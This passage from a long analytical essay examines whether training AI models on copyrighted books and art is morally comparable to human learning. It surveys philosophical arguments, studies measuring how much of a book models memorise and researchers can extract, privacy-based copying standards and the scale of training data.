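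A pirate caught with a warehouse of unsold books cannot use this defence, because he made them for people to read, even though nobody has read them yet. But training copies serve only to extract knowledge of how such works are put together, which is the kind of knowledge that Willes's poet took from his epic. Bracha also has a practical objection to relying on fair use. Defendants must prove it, and the process is slow and unpredictable and favours those who can afford long lawsuits.

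He agrees that the court was right to let Accolade copy Sega's code, but thinks it gave the wrong reason. He also thinks Lemley and Casey saw the point but still followed existing case law. On his account, whether a company trains on stop signs or novels makes no difference. Competition makes no difference either, unless the competing product itself contains protected expression.

The doorstop example does not fully support Bracha's argument. A blank book would hold a door open just as well, but it would teach a model nothing. Everything the company gets from its 200 scans comes from the words their authors chose, which is why Lemley and Casey hesitate. Bracha would reply that the student also gets everything from the words, and that both take away general skill, which nobody owns. This is a serious reply, but it rests on the claim that training amounts to learning and leaves the expression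 behind, not on the fact that nobody reads the copies. If a model can reproduce long passages from a novel, then people can read those passages after all. Bracha accepts that output that closely resembles a protected work may infringe.

His conclusion is also about the proper scope of copyright, and the developers' moral claim is wider than that. He says the fears for authors' incomes and human creativity may be justified, but that copyright is the wrong tool for addressing them. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think the company owes the novelists something under another rule.

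Models may serve the circulation of ideas less well than human learners do. Willes's poet publishes his epics, and others can learn from them in turn. The company's customers can read and learn from the novels they order, so some of what it took returns to the public. But the company can keep the weights private, and these hold most of what the training produced. The circulation of ideas is therefore a stronger reason to allow training when a company publishes its weights than when it only rents out access.

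### The farmer's wheat

Many artists think that developers who compare AI training to human learning ignore the people who did the work. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) quotes a digital artist who compares training data to wheat. In the artist's analogy, bakers buy wheat from farmers, but AI companies have built robots that fly to the fields, harvest the wheat without asking and deliver it to the baker. The artist writes that the companies' defenders then treat the complaint as an objection to bread.

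Goetze considers several meanings of "theft" and rejects most of them. Training is not a heist, because the artist still has her picture. It is not plagiarism in the sense of copying, because image generators reproduce a training picture only occasionally. What remains is the theft of labour, which Goetze explains with the help of the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke:

1. Every person owns herself, and therefore owns her labour.
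2. When she works on materials that she has a right to use, she mixes her labour with them and comes to own the product.
3. An artist works on materials that are open to everyone, such as language, stories and techniques, so she owns the picture that she makes out of them.
4. A developer who uses her picture without permission to build a model is like someone who steals grain and bakes a cake. His own work on the cake does not give him a right to it.

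As it stands, this argument implies that the student did wrong too. She also took the products of 200 people's labour without asking and made something new out of them. Buying the books doesn't distinguish her from the company, which bought its books too. Goetze acknowledges the dilemma that either much of art is theft or AI art isn't.

Goetze's answer relies first on what artists expect. They share their work knowing that other people will look at it, imitate it and be inspired by it, and they generally approve. They had no such understanding with companies that collect pictures by the billion. Goetze compares them to people who tell their friends about their lives on Facebook and later discover that the company has used the information to target advertisements, which they hadn't agreed to. So a developer, unlike a fellow artist, needs explicit consent.

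This explains much of the anger, but it makes the student's freedom depend on the novelists' goodwill. Suppose one of the 200 novelists prints a notice at the front of her book forbidding readers to learn from it how to write. The student reads the notice, ignores it and learns a lot. The novelist clearly hasn't consented, but few people would say the student has wronged her. If the student hasn't wronged her, the student never needed her consent, and a lack of consent alone can't make training wrong. Goetze would need another reason why companies must ask for consent when students needn't.

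Goetze's second answer starts from Locke, who held that a person may take things from the common stock only if she leaves "enough, and as good" for others. Training uses up no pictures, but Goetze argues that income, opportunity and the social basis of self-respect also need a fair distribution, and borrows John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Image generators take work from artists, many of whom are already poorly paid, and the gains go to large technology companies. Because the generators do this quickly and on a huge scale, royalties would not put it right. Goetze adds that when companies disregard the wishes of a whole profession, they damage its members' self-respect.

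This objection doesn't apply to the student, who will write one novel every few years, but it isn't really an objection to taking the pictures either. Goetze accepts in a note that an image generator trained on pictures in the public domain, or with the artists' permission, could avoid the faults of the popular ones. Such a generator might put just as many illustrators out of work. If the wrong is the lost income, training on licensed pictures doesn't prevent it. If the wrong is taking the pictures, Goetze still has to explain why the student's taking is innocent.

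### What creators give each other

Bozenhard cites the philosopher Shoemaker on how artists unavoidably learn from and imitate one another. Shoemaker denies that AI art resembles theft, and imagines a popular digital artist, David Davidson, whose fans use the image generator Midjourney to make pictures in his style. Davidson might complain that he is losing commissions, that the software profits from his effort, or that he no longer controls what appears in his style.

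Shoemaker finds all three complaints understandable but thinks none of them is a case of theft. Hand weavers also lost their living to machines, and nobody calls that theft. Every artist profits from the work of earlier artists, and a right to stop this would turn copyright into something like a patent. Under such a right, struggling artists would probably pay more in licence fees than they received. A human who imitates Davidson's style takes away Davidson's control over it just as much as Midjourney does.

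Shoemaker's main argument is that any rule strong enough to stop the company would also stop the student. This is true of a rule about what the learner takes from a work, but a rule can also depend on who is learning, as it does in McIntyre's argument from freedom of thought. Shoemaker regards a right aimed only at AI training as arbitrary, motivated only by a wish to protect one profession. But a restriction on machines isn't arbitrary if people are free to learn for a reason that applies only to people.

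Shoemaker does see one relevant difference. Human artists add to the stock of art they draw on, and each can accept only so many commissions, which leaves room for others. They are like native plants that enrich the soil earlier plants made, while AI images are more like an invasive species that could crowd the rest out. Shoemaker would greatly increase public funding for the arts and leave copyright alone.

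The arts survive through this give and take, but each learner doesn't have to contribute to be free to learn. Many people read novels all their lives and never write anything themselves, and nobody thinks they have abused their freedom. An artistic community can support any number of these readers because they don't make it harder for others to contribute. If a company does make it harder, the complaint is about its effect on other creators, and it would still be fair however the company obtained its training data.

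### The gallery that bans cameras

McIntyre's preferred argument avoids these difficulties by making no claim about learning. As Bozenhard reports it, the argument compares a website to an art gallery. A gallery's owner may forbid photography while still letting visitors look at the pictures and learn whatever they like from them. Likewise, whoever runs a website may block the programs that collect training data while letting people browse.

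This doesn't affect the student, since she uses her eyes. If she started photographing the walls, the gallery could rightly stop her too. The argument also directly counters Perault's complaint about technical barriers and contracts, since on McIntyre's view a publisher who blocks crawlers is doing what any gallery may do. Perault also wants to balance openness for readers with control for publishers, so the two may disagree more about how much publishers should be able to block than about the principle.

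Bozenhard objects that McIntyre's argument gives the right to the wrong person, because it is meant to show that creators may restrict the technologies that capture their work, but the owner of the gallery or website does the restricting. McIntyre acknowledges this, but answers that creators sometimes have considerable leverage and can negotiate for protection. Bozenhard thinks this is true only of a few famous artists. Most artists need galleries for buyers, reputation and prices, and they need the big platforms even more. A platform can also change its rules or train on the work itself. Meta uses public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram going back to 2007. In many countries users have no practical way to opt out, so an illustrator who objects would have to leave Instagram and lose her audience.

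The objection shows that the gallery argument does little to protect artists, though the argument may still be correct, because the right it relies on could exist but belong to someone other than the artists. Artists would find it no easier to bargain with AI companies. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* cites a British assessment warning that rights holders can be in a weaker negotiating position when there are few AI developers. Bozenhard prefers to base a restriction on the learner's responsibility for how it uses other people's work. He argues that models, unlike people, cannot bear that responsibility.

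The argument has another gap, unrelated to bargaining power. A gallery controls its rooms and a website controls its pages, but a novelist has no such control over a book that somebody has bought and taken home. When the company scans its own 200 copies in its own office, it doesn't need anyone else to grant it access.

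## How much of a work a trained model keeps

Bracha's defence of the company's 200 scans depends on what training leaves in the weights. If the weights hold only general skill, the company took what the student took, but if they hold the novels themselves, it kept something the student mostly forgot. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) notes that in court, authors call models giant copying machines, while companies say that a model contains only "statistical correlations". The paper's measurements fit neither description, because the same model can hold almost all of one novel and hardly any of another.

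### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT, given the opening of a *Times* article, would reproduce hundreds of words of the rest with only a few scattered changes. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, defines the terms researchers now use for such cases. A model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Extraction is when a user intentionally gets such a copy from the model. Regurgitation is when the model outputs one, whether or not the user wanted it.

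Memorisation refers to what a model's weights store, while extraction and regurgitation refer to what the model outputs. A model could store a whole novel without any user seeing a line of it, because nobody asked or because the company filters the output. A low count of copies in users' conversations therefore doesn't show that the weights contain no memorised text, and one successful extraction doesn't show that ordinary users often receive copies.

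Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that a model's weights store statistical relationships, which are strong enough to regenerate a work the model has memorised. The weights do not hold the work as a disk holds a file. The toy model regenerated Austen's sentence after ten passes over it. Whether the law should call such weights a copy is a separate question.

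### Multiplying the probabilities

To test for memorisation, researchers take a passage from a book, feed the first half to the model, and calculate how likely the model is to produce the second half word for word. To get the probability of the whole passage, they multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens in turn:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

The usual test passage is 50 tokens long, or about 38 words. The probability that a model generates the whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, which shrinks quickly unless the model is nearly certain at every step.

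| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 60% |
| 95% | about 8% |
| 90% | about 0.5% |
| 87% | about 0.1% |
| 50% | less than one in a quadrillion |

A writer of ordinary prose has some choice at almost every word, so even a good predictor of English should give any particular run of 38 words a tiny probability. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each token.

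To check that luck or a general command of English could not produce such scores, the researchers also ran the test on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models in the study. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these novels, the most likely passage had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. From one recent book they recovered only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

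### Two hundred books

For the main experiment, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. Books3 is a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers, including Meta, used for training. The researchers picked 100 of the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They then tested a passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated how much of the text lay inside at least one extractable passage.

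Most models kept little of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. The researchers could extract about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from it. The table gives the share of two books that they could extract at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Pythia is a smaller model also trained on Books3.

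| Model | Book | At least 1% likely | At least 10% likely | At least 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Average extraction rates hide large differences between books. Only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the same model held practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer can truthfully quote the average, but Orwell's estate would reasonably want the figure for his book.

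The researchers could recover about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with a 50-token cue, and nearly 80 per cent with an 800-token cue. A low score on a test with a short cue therefore doesn't always mean that the model kept little.

The tester needs a copy of the book to supply the cues for this test, so Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B without one. They typed in the opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let the model continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical.

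The researchers sampled one in a thousand of the books in Books3 and picked half of those non-randomly, so nobody can calculate from their results how many books a large model has memorized.

### What came out of commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and they filter its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still extract books from four commercial models. They tried 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, in August and September 2025, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

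Researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. The longest passage ran to 9,070 words. They also recovered more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, and the researchers recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in any of the models' training data. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. A low score can also mean that the model refused to continue, not that the book is missing from its weights. Companies have since replaced all four models, and the results don't show how much the current ones hold.

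A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 4 per cent from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3 was about 3,700. The student who remembers some scenes vividly and a few sentences exactly could not write out that much of any of her novels.

In ordinary use, ChatGPT rarely reproduces text word for word. In the lawsuit that the *Times* and other publishers brought, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word reproductions, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The number comes from a party to the case, but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, reports that the publishers' own experts found rates as low or lower, and that the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. When those experts used more than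 250 million prompts to try to extract articles, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works.

These rates are low partly because few people ask a chatbot to recite a newspaper article. They are therefore weak evidence of how much of the *Times* the model's weights retain, though they are good evidence that ChatGPT rarely substitutes for a copy of the paper. Even at a rate of one in 830,000, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 reproductions.

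### Why one book stays and another fades

Llama most likely memorised *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim* because of repetition. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) lists repetition among the clearest predictors of memorisation. Each extra copy in the training data moves the model's weights again in the same direction. Famous novels appear in pirated collections, and fans and reviewers quote them across the web. Cooper and colleagues found that models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both full of famous lines that many websites repeat.

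Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the data before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about ten times less often. This works best against whole copies of a page or book, since a line of Morrison's quoted in ten thousand different essays is much harder to remove.

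Larger models also tend to memorise more. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on identical data and finds that the smaller one memorised up to 50 per cent less. Because programmers often write nearly the same code, the paper subtracts what a similar model could produce without having seen the particular examples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds that larger versions of Llama 2 held more of *The Great Gatsby* than smaller ones. It also finds passages that a word-for-word test misses because the model changes a token or two.

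A model's size and a book's repetition in the training data do not fully determine how much of the book the model keeps. Llama 3.1 70B held about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size held about 4 and 6 per cent. Developers' choices about data and training evidently matter a great deal, though outsiders seldom know them.

Some models memorise very little. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a model trained further on a large collection of web pages in European Portuguese. When the model was given the first half of a sampled document and asked for the rest, the longest match with the original was six words or fewer in more than 99 per cent of cases.

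Image models show a similar pattern. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most often repeated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. They found about a hundred near copies. This shows that such models can reproduce their training pictures, but the number is small given that the researchers searched where copies were most likely.

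### Whether the experiments prove too much

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) doubt that extracting text from a model shows that the model contains a copy. They compare extraction with studies in which scientists reconstruct a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. The scan carries information about the picture, but nobody concludes that her brain contains a copy. The reconstruction software has learned what photographs usually look like and fills in whatever is missing. They argue that a researcher who extracts passages of *The Great Gatsby* by typing in other passages from the book also supplies part of the result.

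This is a reasonable criticism of the fifty-token test, which gives the model half of every passage. It has less force against the *Harry Potter* experiment, in which the model produced the book after researchers gave it the first few syllables. The model must have memorized the text, because if a general knowledge of English and of boarding-school stories were enough, it would have reproduced the novels from 2025 too.

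Haviv and colleagues also point to mathematical results suggesting that some kinds of learning are impossible unless the model retains information about individual examples. If so, requiring models to keep nothing would in effect ban that kind of training. They acknowledge that the results don't establish whether the retained information is protected expression. So a developer cannot use them to argue that a model needs to retain the text of *1984* to write good English, and Llama's very low scores on most of the 200 books are evidence against that idea.

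Their most useful point is that models can copy without memorising. An image generator can draw Super Mario in poses that appear in none of its training pictures, and the drawings may still infringe, because copyright protects a distinctive character as well as a particular image. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they got no passages that counted as near-verbatim, but the model wrote its own scene in which Ser Waymar, a character from the opening chapter, fights the Others in the snow. A test for matching words would give that scene a score of zero. A person who has read the book once could write a similar scene, and copyright might stop her from publishing it, so this kind of copying doesn't distinguish AI training from human learning.

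### What people remember word for word

The Copyright Office was right that readers keep imperfect impressions. People usually forget exact wording within moments of hearing or reading it. In a 1967 study, *Recognition Memory for Syntactic and Semantic Aspects of Connected Discourse*, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to listeners and tested them on a sentence from each. After about half a minute of further speech, they could seldom tell whether the wording had changed, but they still noticed changes in meaning.

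Some people do learn long works by heart. Sumner, in *The Model Cannot Hold*, an essay on the *Times* lawsuit, uses poetry recitation to think about memory in language models. An extreme example is JB, the subject of *Memorising Milton's Paradise Lost* (2010) by John Seamon and colleagues. He began learning the poem at 58 and finished about nine years and thousands of hours later, when he recited all 10,565 lines over a weekend. When he was 74, the psychologists read him two lines at a time from various parts of the poem and asked for the next ten, much as Cooper and colleagues cued their models, and he did extremely well.

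A person can memorize a whole book word for word, as JB did, but it took him years of deliberate work to learn that one poem. Llama 3.1 70B memorized *Harry Potter*, *1984* and several other books as a side effect of training on an enormous amount of text.

JB's case is also a problem for critics, because people need no permission to remember what they read, however exactly. A memorised novel in a model's weights therefore doesn't by itself show that the company has gone beyond what people may do. But memorisation does undermine the defence that training extracts skill and leaves the expression behind, which Bracha, Lemley and Casey all rely on. That defence fails for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. A developer could argue instead that its model is like JB, but it would then have to explain why a company may sell access to a memory like his.

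People also copy without knowing it, as George Harrison did. In Alan Brown and Dana Murphy's *Cryptomnesia* (1989), small groups took turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each person was later asked to recall her own answers and to think of new ones. Depending on the task, roughly 3 to 9 per cent of answers repeated what somebody else had already offered. These were single words in a setting that made confusion easy, so that rate shouldn't be compared with the one in OpenAI's conversations. But the experiment shows that a person's sincere belief that her work is original is poor evidence that it is. A developer is better placed than Harrison was to catch copying, since it can search its training files for a tune before releasing one.

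### A mathematical standard for not copying

Some computer scientists have proposed a precise test of whether a model has learned from a work without copying it. They borrow the idea from differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal information in a database. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning with a dispute in which Bob accuses Alice of copying his work. Alice can reply that she never saw it, or that she would probably have produced the same thing without seeing it. The first reply is already a defence in copyright law, and differential privacy expresses the second as a formula.

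Imagine training a model twice, on collections that differ only in whether they include one particular novel. For any result E, such as the model producing a page of that novel, the training method must satisfy

P(E with the novel) ≤ e^ε × P(E without the novel) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, training on the novel can make any output at most e^ε times as likely, or about 2.7 times when ε = 1. If a model that never saw the novel would produce a certain page once in a quadrillion attempts, a model trained on it would produce that page at most about 2.7 times in a quadrillion. To achieve this, developers typically limit how far any one example can move the weights and add random noise during training, which usually makes the model somewhat worse.

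The guarantee covers one copy of one work. If the same novel appears ten times in the data, the factor grows to e^10, or about 22,000, unless the developer treats all the copies as a single item. So the bound is weakest for popular, often-repeated books, which models are most likely to memorise.

Nikhil Vyas and colleagues proposed a looser standard called near access-freeness. It requires that no output be much more likely from the finished model than from a "safe" model, which might be one that was not trained on the work. Unlike differential privacy, it restricts only what the model produces, not what its weights contain.

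Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that both standards prohibit too much because they treat any strong influence as suspect. The rap group 2 Live Crew could hardly have written its parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" without hearing the original, but the US Supreme Court treated the parody as a fair use. An account of a bookkeeping method may depend entirely on the book that introduced it and still be lawful, because nobody owns the method.

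The standards also allow too much. Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph would pass the test for Goldsmith's work, yet it could still produce pictures that copy her composition and lighting.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that the first problem is hard to fix by choosing a safe model that was trained on the protected work but uses it only in permitted ways. The finished model has to stay close to the safe model for every protected work at once. If the safe model for *1984* wasn't trained on *Harry Potter*, it will almost never produce a lawful parody of *Harry Potter*, so the finished model may not produce one either. The designer would have to let *Harry Potter* influence all the safe models, which makes it hard to say what they are safe from.

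Many image models may come close to such a standard without any special training. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) developed a way to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the model. They found that with enough training data, they could often remove any one picture, or everything by any one creator, without affecting a generated image. A developer could cite this as evidence that no single artist's work was taken. An artist could answer that the image still depended on all the artists together, and that a company that takes a little from each of a million people has still taken something. Removing one creator's work also does little to protect characters such as Super Mario, because thousands of people have drawn them.

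Human learners would often fail these tests. If one of the 200 novels taught the student how to hold back a secret, she might have been thousands of times less likely to write her book without it, even though she copied none of its wording. So a model that passed would depend less on each of its sources than many good writers do on theirs. Failing is much less informative, because the formula can't distinguish borrowing a technique from copying a page.

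### Where the difference holds

The published evidence of copying is strongest for famous books in large models and for some pictures that appeared many times in the training data. Llama's retention of *Harry Potter* shows that training can preserve a work's wording. For an obscure novel in a small model, or for most of the 200 books in most of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested, the weights appear to keep less of the wording than an attentive reader might. For books between these extremes, such as *Beloved*, how much a model appears to keep depends on the length of the cue.

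The company with the 200 novels might or might not end up with a model that keeps long passages from them. None of its books need be famous, and it can delete duplicates. But to learn as much as possible from so few books, it might train on them many times, and each pass repeats the text as a duplicate would. The company can test the result, since it has both the novels and the weights. The experiments by Cooper and colleagues took 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor for 14 models, or about 28 days per model, so a company with 28 processors could test its model in about a day. If the test recovered long passages from one of the novels, the company could not claim to have learned from that book only as the student did. A novelist whose book left no such trace would need a different complaint, such as how many books the machine can read or write.

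## Whether the amount read matters

The company and the student learn from the same 200 novels, so their intake of those books differs only in speed. Developers of general models also train on far more text than anyone could read. The third premise of the argument from human learning is that neither the speed nor the amount matters morally.

Reading speed alone plausibly doesn't change what a reader owes authors. If a student could read and understand 200 novels in a weekend, nobody would think she owed the novelists more than a slower student who read the same books. Judging whether the amount read matters requires some arithmetic first.

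### A lifetime of reading

Brauneis assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Someone who reads at that speed for an hour a day, for 60 years, gets through about 330 million words:

250 words × 60 minutes = 15,000 words a day

15,000 words × 365 days = 5.475 million words a year

5.475 million words × 60 years = 328.5 million words

This is roughly 3,300 novels of 100,000 words each.

Developers count tokens, so comparing training with human reading requires converting tokens to words. Brauneis treats 13 trillion tokens, the reported total for OpenAI's GPT-4, as about 10 trillion words, or 1.3 tokens per word. According to Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the main phase of training the model of that name used 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, news and code, and the company tried to exclude AI-written text. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer,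 gives a total of 33 trillion tokens for its V4-Pro model.

| Model | Tokens | Words, at 1.3 tokens each | Lifetimes of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 trillion | 10 trillion | about 30,000 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 30 trillion | 23 trillion | about 70,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 25 trillion | about 77,000 |

GPT-4's training apparently took three months. At that rate, the computers processed a lifetime's reading about every four minutes.

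These figures are rough, partly because tokenizers differ. *Motif 3* (2026), another model's technical report, estimates that the model's 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion under the tokenizers of comparable models. A total can also count the same text several times if the developer repeats it, and much of the text is code. The Chinese company MiniMax reports data on the order of 100 trillion tokens, but that includes images. Even if nine-tenths of Microsoft's tokens were code or repeats, the rest would fill 7,000 lifetimes of reading.

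Outsiders know much less about whose work is in these collections. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 27 releases of open-weight models. They judged that 23 adequately disclosed the size of the training data, but only five explained how the developer had acquired it, and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject. A novelist can therefore often learn how much data a model was trained on without learning whether it included her book.

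A person learns to write well from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model, so a defender of training could fairly say that the amount models read reflects how inefficiently they learn. But this doesn't answer an author who objects to how much was taken.

### Thousands of books and millions

*Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) compares human and AI copying by number of books. A person who made an unauthorised copy of every book she read in order to learn from it would seldom copy more than a few thousand in her life. The Books3 collection has nearly 200,000 books, and LibGen, a pirate library that developers have probably used, has more than 4.5 million. At 3,300 books per lifetime, Books3 would take about 60 lifetimes to read and LibGen nearly 1,400. Atkinson and Morrison conclude that excusing AI companies' copying would extend fair use well beyond anything a person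 could claim.

This contrast is more about copying than learning. As Atkinson stresses in the consistency argument, a person who copies a few thousand books has no permission for those either, so copying more books makes an existing wrong worse. The contrast doesn't show that a company that bought 4.5 million books would be doing something a reader isn't allowed to do.

Atkinson and Morrison also discuss a case in which mass copying seems acceptable. Google copied websites on an enormous scale to build its search engine, but the engine sent people to those sites, so their owners gained too. If that is why the copying was acceptable, then whether copying is acceptable doesn't depend only on the number of pages copied.

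### Permissions that rely on human limits

Advocates of learnright claim that people may learn freely only because they can learn so little. Brauneis finds support for a similar claim in the structure of copyright. Owners have rights over lasting copies, such as the rights to reproduce and distribute a book, and rights over performances and displays, which end when the song stops or the visitor leaves the gallery. US law restricts performances and displays much less. It doesn't cover private ones and lists eleven exceptions for public ones.

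Brauneis attributes the difference to the weakness of human memory. He imagines a world where everyone has near-perfect recall. Showing somebody a novel once would then be as good as giving her a copy, because she could reread it from memory whenever she liked. He thinks copyright would look very different in that world and might well control private showings.

Streaming gives him a real example. Under US law, a service that chooses the order of the songs it plays can use a statutory licence, so it need not negotiate with each owner. A service that lets listeners pick any song at any time must make a deal with the owner of each recording. Listeners hear the same recordings on both, but someone who can replay a song at will has little reason to buy it, so Congress set different rules for different degrees of control.

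Brauneis uses the amount read to answer the claim that copying for training is just a machine's way of reading. He replies that a computer deserves the same treatment as a reader only if it does no more than a person could do without a copy. No person could read 10 trillion words, which would take about 76,000 years without a break. A large team might, but its members would need lasting copies to make sure they were all analysing the same text in the same way. He adds that if training counted as mere reading, even training on pirated books would not infringe copyright.

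Brauneis's example from image models is less convincing. To train one, software typically adds visual noise to a picture in stages and teaches the model to remove it. Around fifty stages can be enough, and the computer makes a recognisable version of the picture in more than half of them. Brauneis grants that these versions may be too short-lived to count as copies in law, but treats them as evidence of a consistency that people could not match without copies. Yet an art student may also go back to the same painting fifty times, and the gallery charges her only for admission.

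A rule designed for ordinary people can tolerate a few exceptional ones. Nobody thinks JB did wrong by learning *Paradise Lost* by heart, but if everyone had his memory and could use it without effort, publishers could hardly sell books as they do now.

However, the thought experiment is about memory, and a model can train on a large amount of text without being able to recall it exactly. Llama 3.1 70B memorized very little of the wording of most books that Cooper and colleagues tested. For those books, the comparison with perfect memory fails, so Brauneis has to rely on the sheer amount of analysis.

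Reading works on a large scale doesn't use them up, whereas taking wood by the lorryload can leave a town with none. If the purpose of the freedom to learn is to spread ideas, as Bracha argues, more learning may be better. The limits on how much people can read may have kept this freedom harmless without being the reason for it. Someone who wants to restrict large-scale learning still has to say what harm those limits prevented.

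### Seeing one person and recording everyone

Privacy is a clear case in which quantity does matter. Companies that automatically collect personal data from websites often defend the practice by saying that the data was already public. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog (2025) reply that people depend on being hard to notice and easy to forget. Passengers on a bus see each other and forget each other when they get off. Someone takes out the rubbish in pyjamas because a neighbour is unlikely to be looking. If cameras recorded all of this and a company analysed it, people would behave differently, even though each moment was already visible to others.

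American courts have accepted this reasoning in some cases. Reporters asked the FBI for its compilations of people's criminal records, arguing that the records were already public. The Supreme Court ruled against them because it saw a "vast difference" between papers scattered across courthouses and a single computerised summary. In *Nader v. General Motors*, a court held that "overzealous" watching of a person in public can violate his privacy. So the amount of an activity can make it wrong even when people do it, and the third premise isn't true of everything people do.

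Solove and Hartzog think it is a mistake to judge scraping one page at a time. Clearview AI collected more than three billion images to build a facial recognition system that police forces use. Looking at one photograph on a stranger's public profile is usually harmless, but the whole collection lets the police identify someone who has never been a suspect.

Training on many novels is only partly comparable to tracking a person's movements. A record of everywhere a woman goes can harm her by revealing an illness or a love affair that no single sighting would reveal, but adding a million other novels to a training set reveals nothing new about the first novelist. The parallel is closer when a developer collects everything by one illustrator. A viewer learns little about how she works from a few of her pictures, while a model trained on thousands of them may be able to imitate her whole style.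 Her complaint would then be about how much of her own work the developer used, regardless of the size of the rest of the collection.

### Adding up small permissions

Defenders of training can answer that if a person may read one book, she may read a second, and that no single book turns a permitted amount into a forbidden one. On this view, reading a very large number of books is permissible too.

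The argument that a company may read millions of books because it may read any one of them would also let it record everyone's movements, since anyone may glance at a passer-by and no particular glance is one too many. A series of acts can be wrong even when no single act is, if together they do harm that none does alone. But it is hard to find such harm in reading itself. A novelist's book goes through the same process whether it is one of 200 or one of four million.

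Together, 70,000 people could lawfully read as much as Microsoft's model processed, but many of them would buy or borrow the same popular novel, and its author would earn royalties on more than one copy. A developer needs at most one copy, which is a reason to ask whether the price of one copy is enough.

Brauneis reports that most developers also dismiss the effect of any one work on a model as infinitesimal. A 100,000-word novel makes up about one part in 230 million of a 23-trillion-word training set. If a developer divided a billion dollars among authors by word count, the novelist would receive about $4.

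The reply that each author contributed only a tiny share is a strange defence, because it gets stronger as the developer takes more. A company that trains on 200 novels can't use it, since each author supplied about one two-hundredth of the novels. A bank clerk who takes one cent from each of a million accounts has stolen $10,000, however little each customer misses the cent. But the clerk is guilty because the money belonged to the customers, and whether authors own any part of what a model learns is the point in dispute. If they do, their shares add up to a large debt, and if they don't, the total is zero however many authors there are. The size of each share affects how much a developer might owe each author and whether the payment is worth the cost of making it, but not whether the developer owes anything.

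### What a difference of degree can justify

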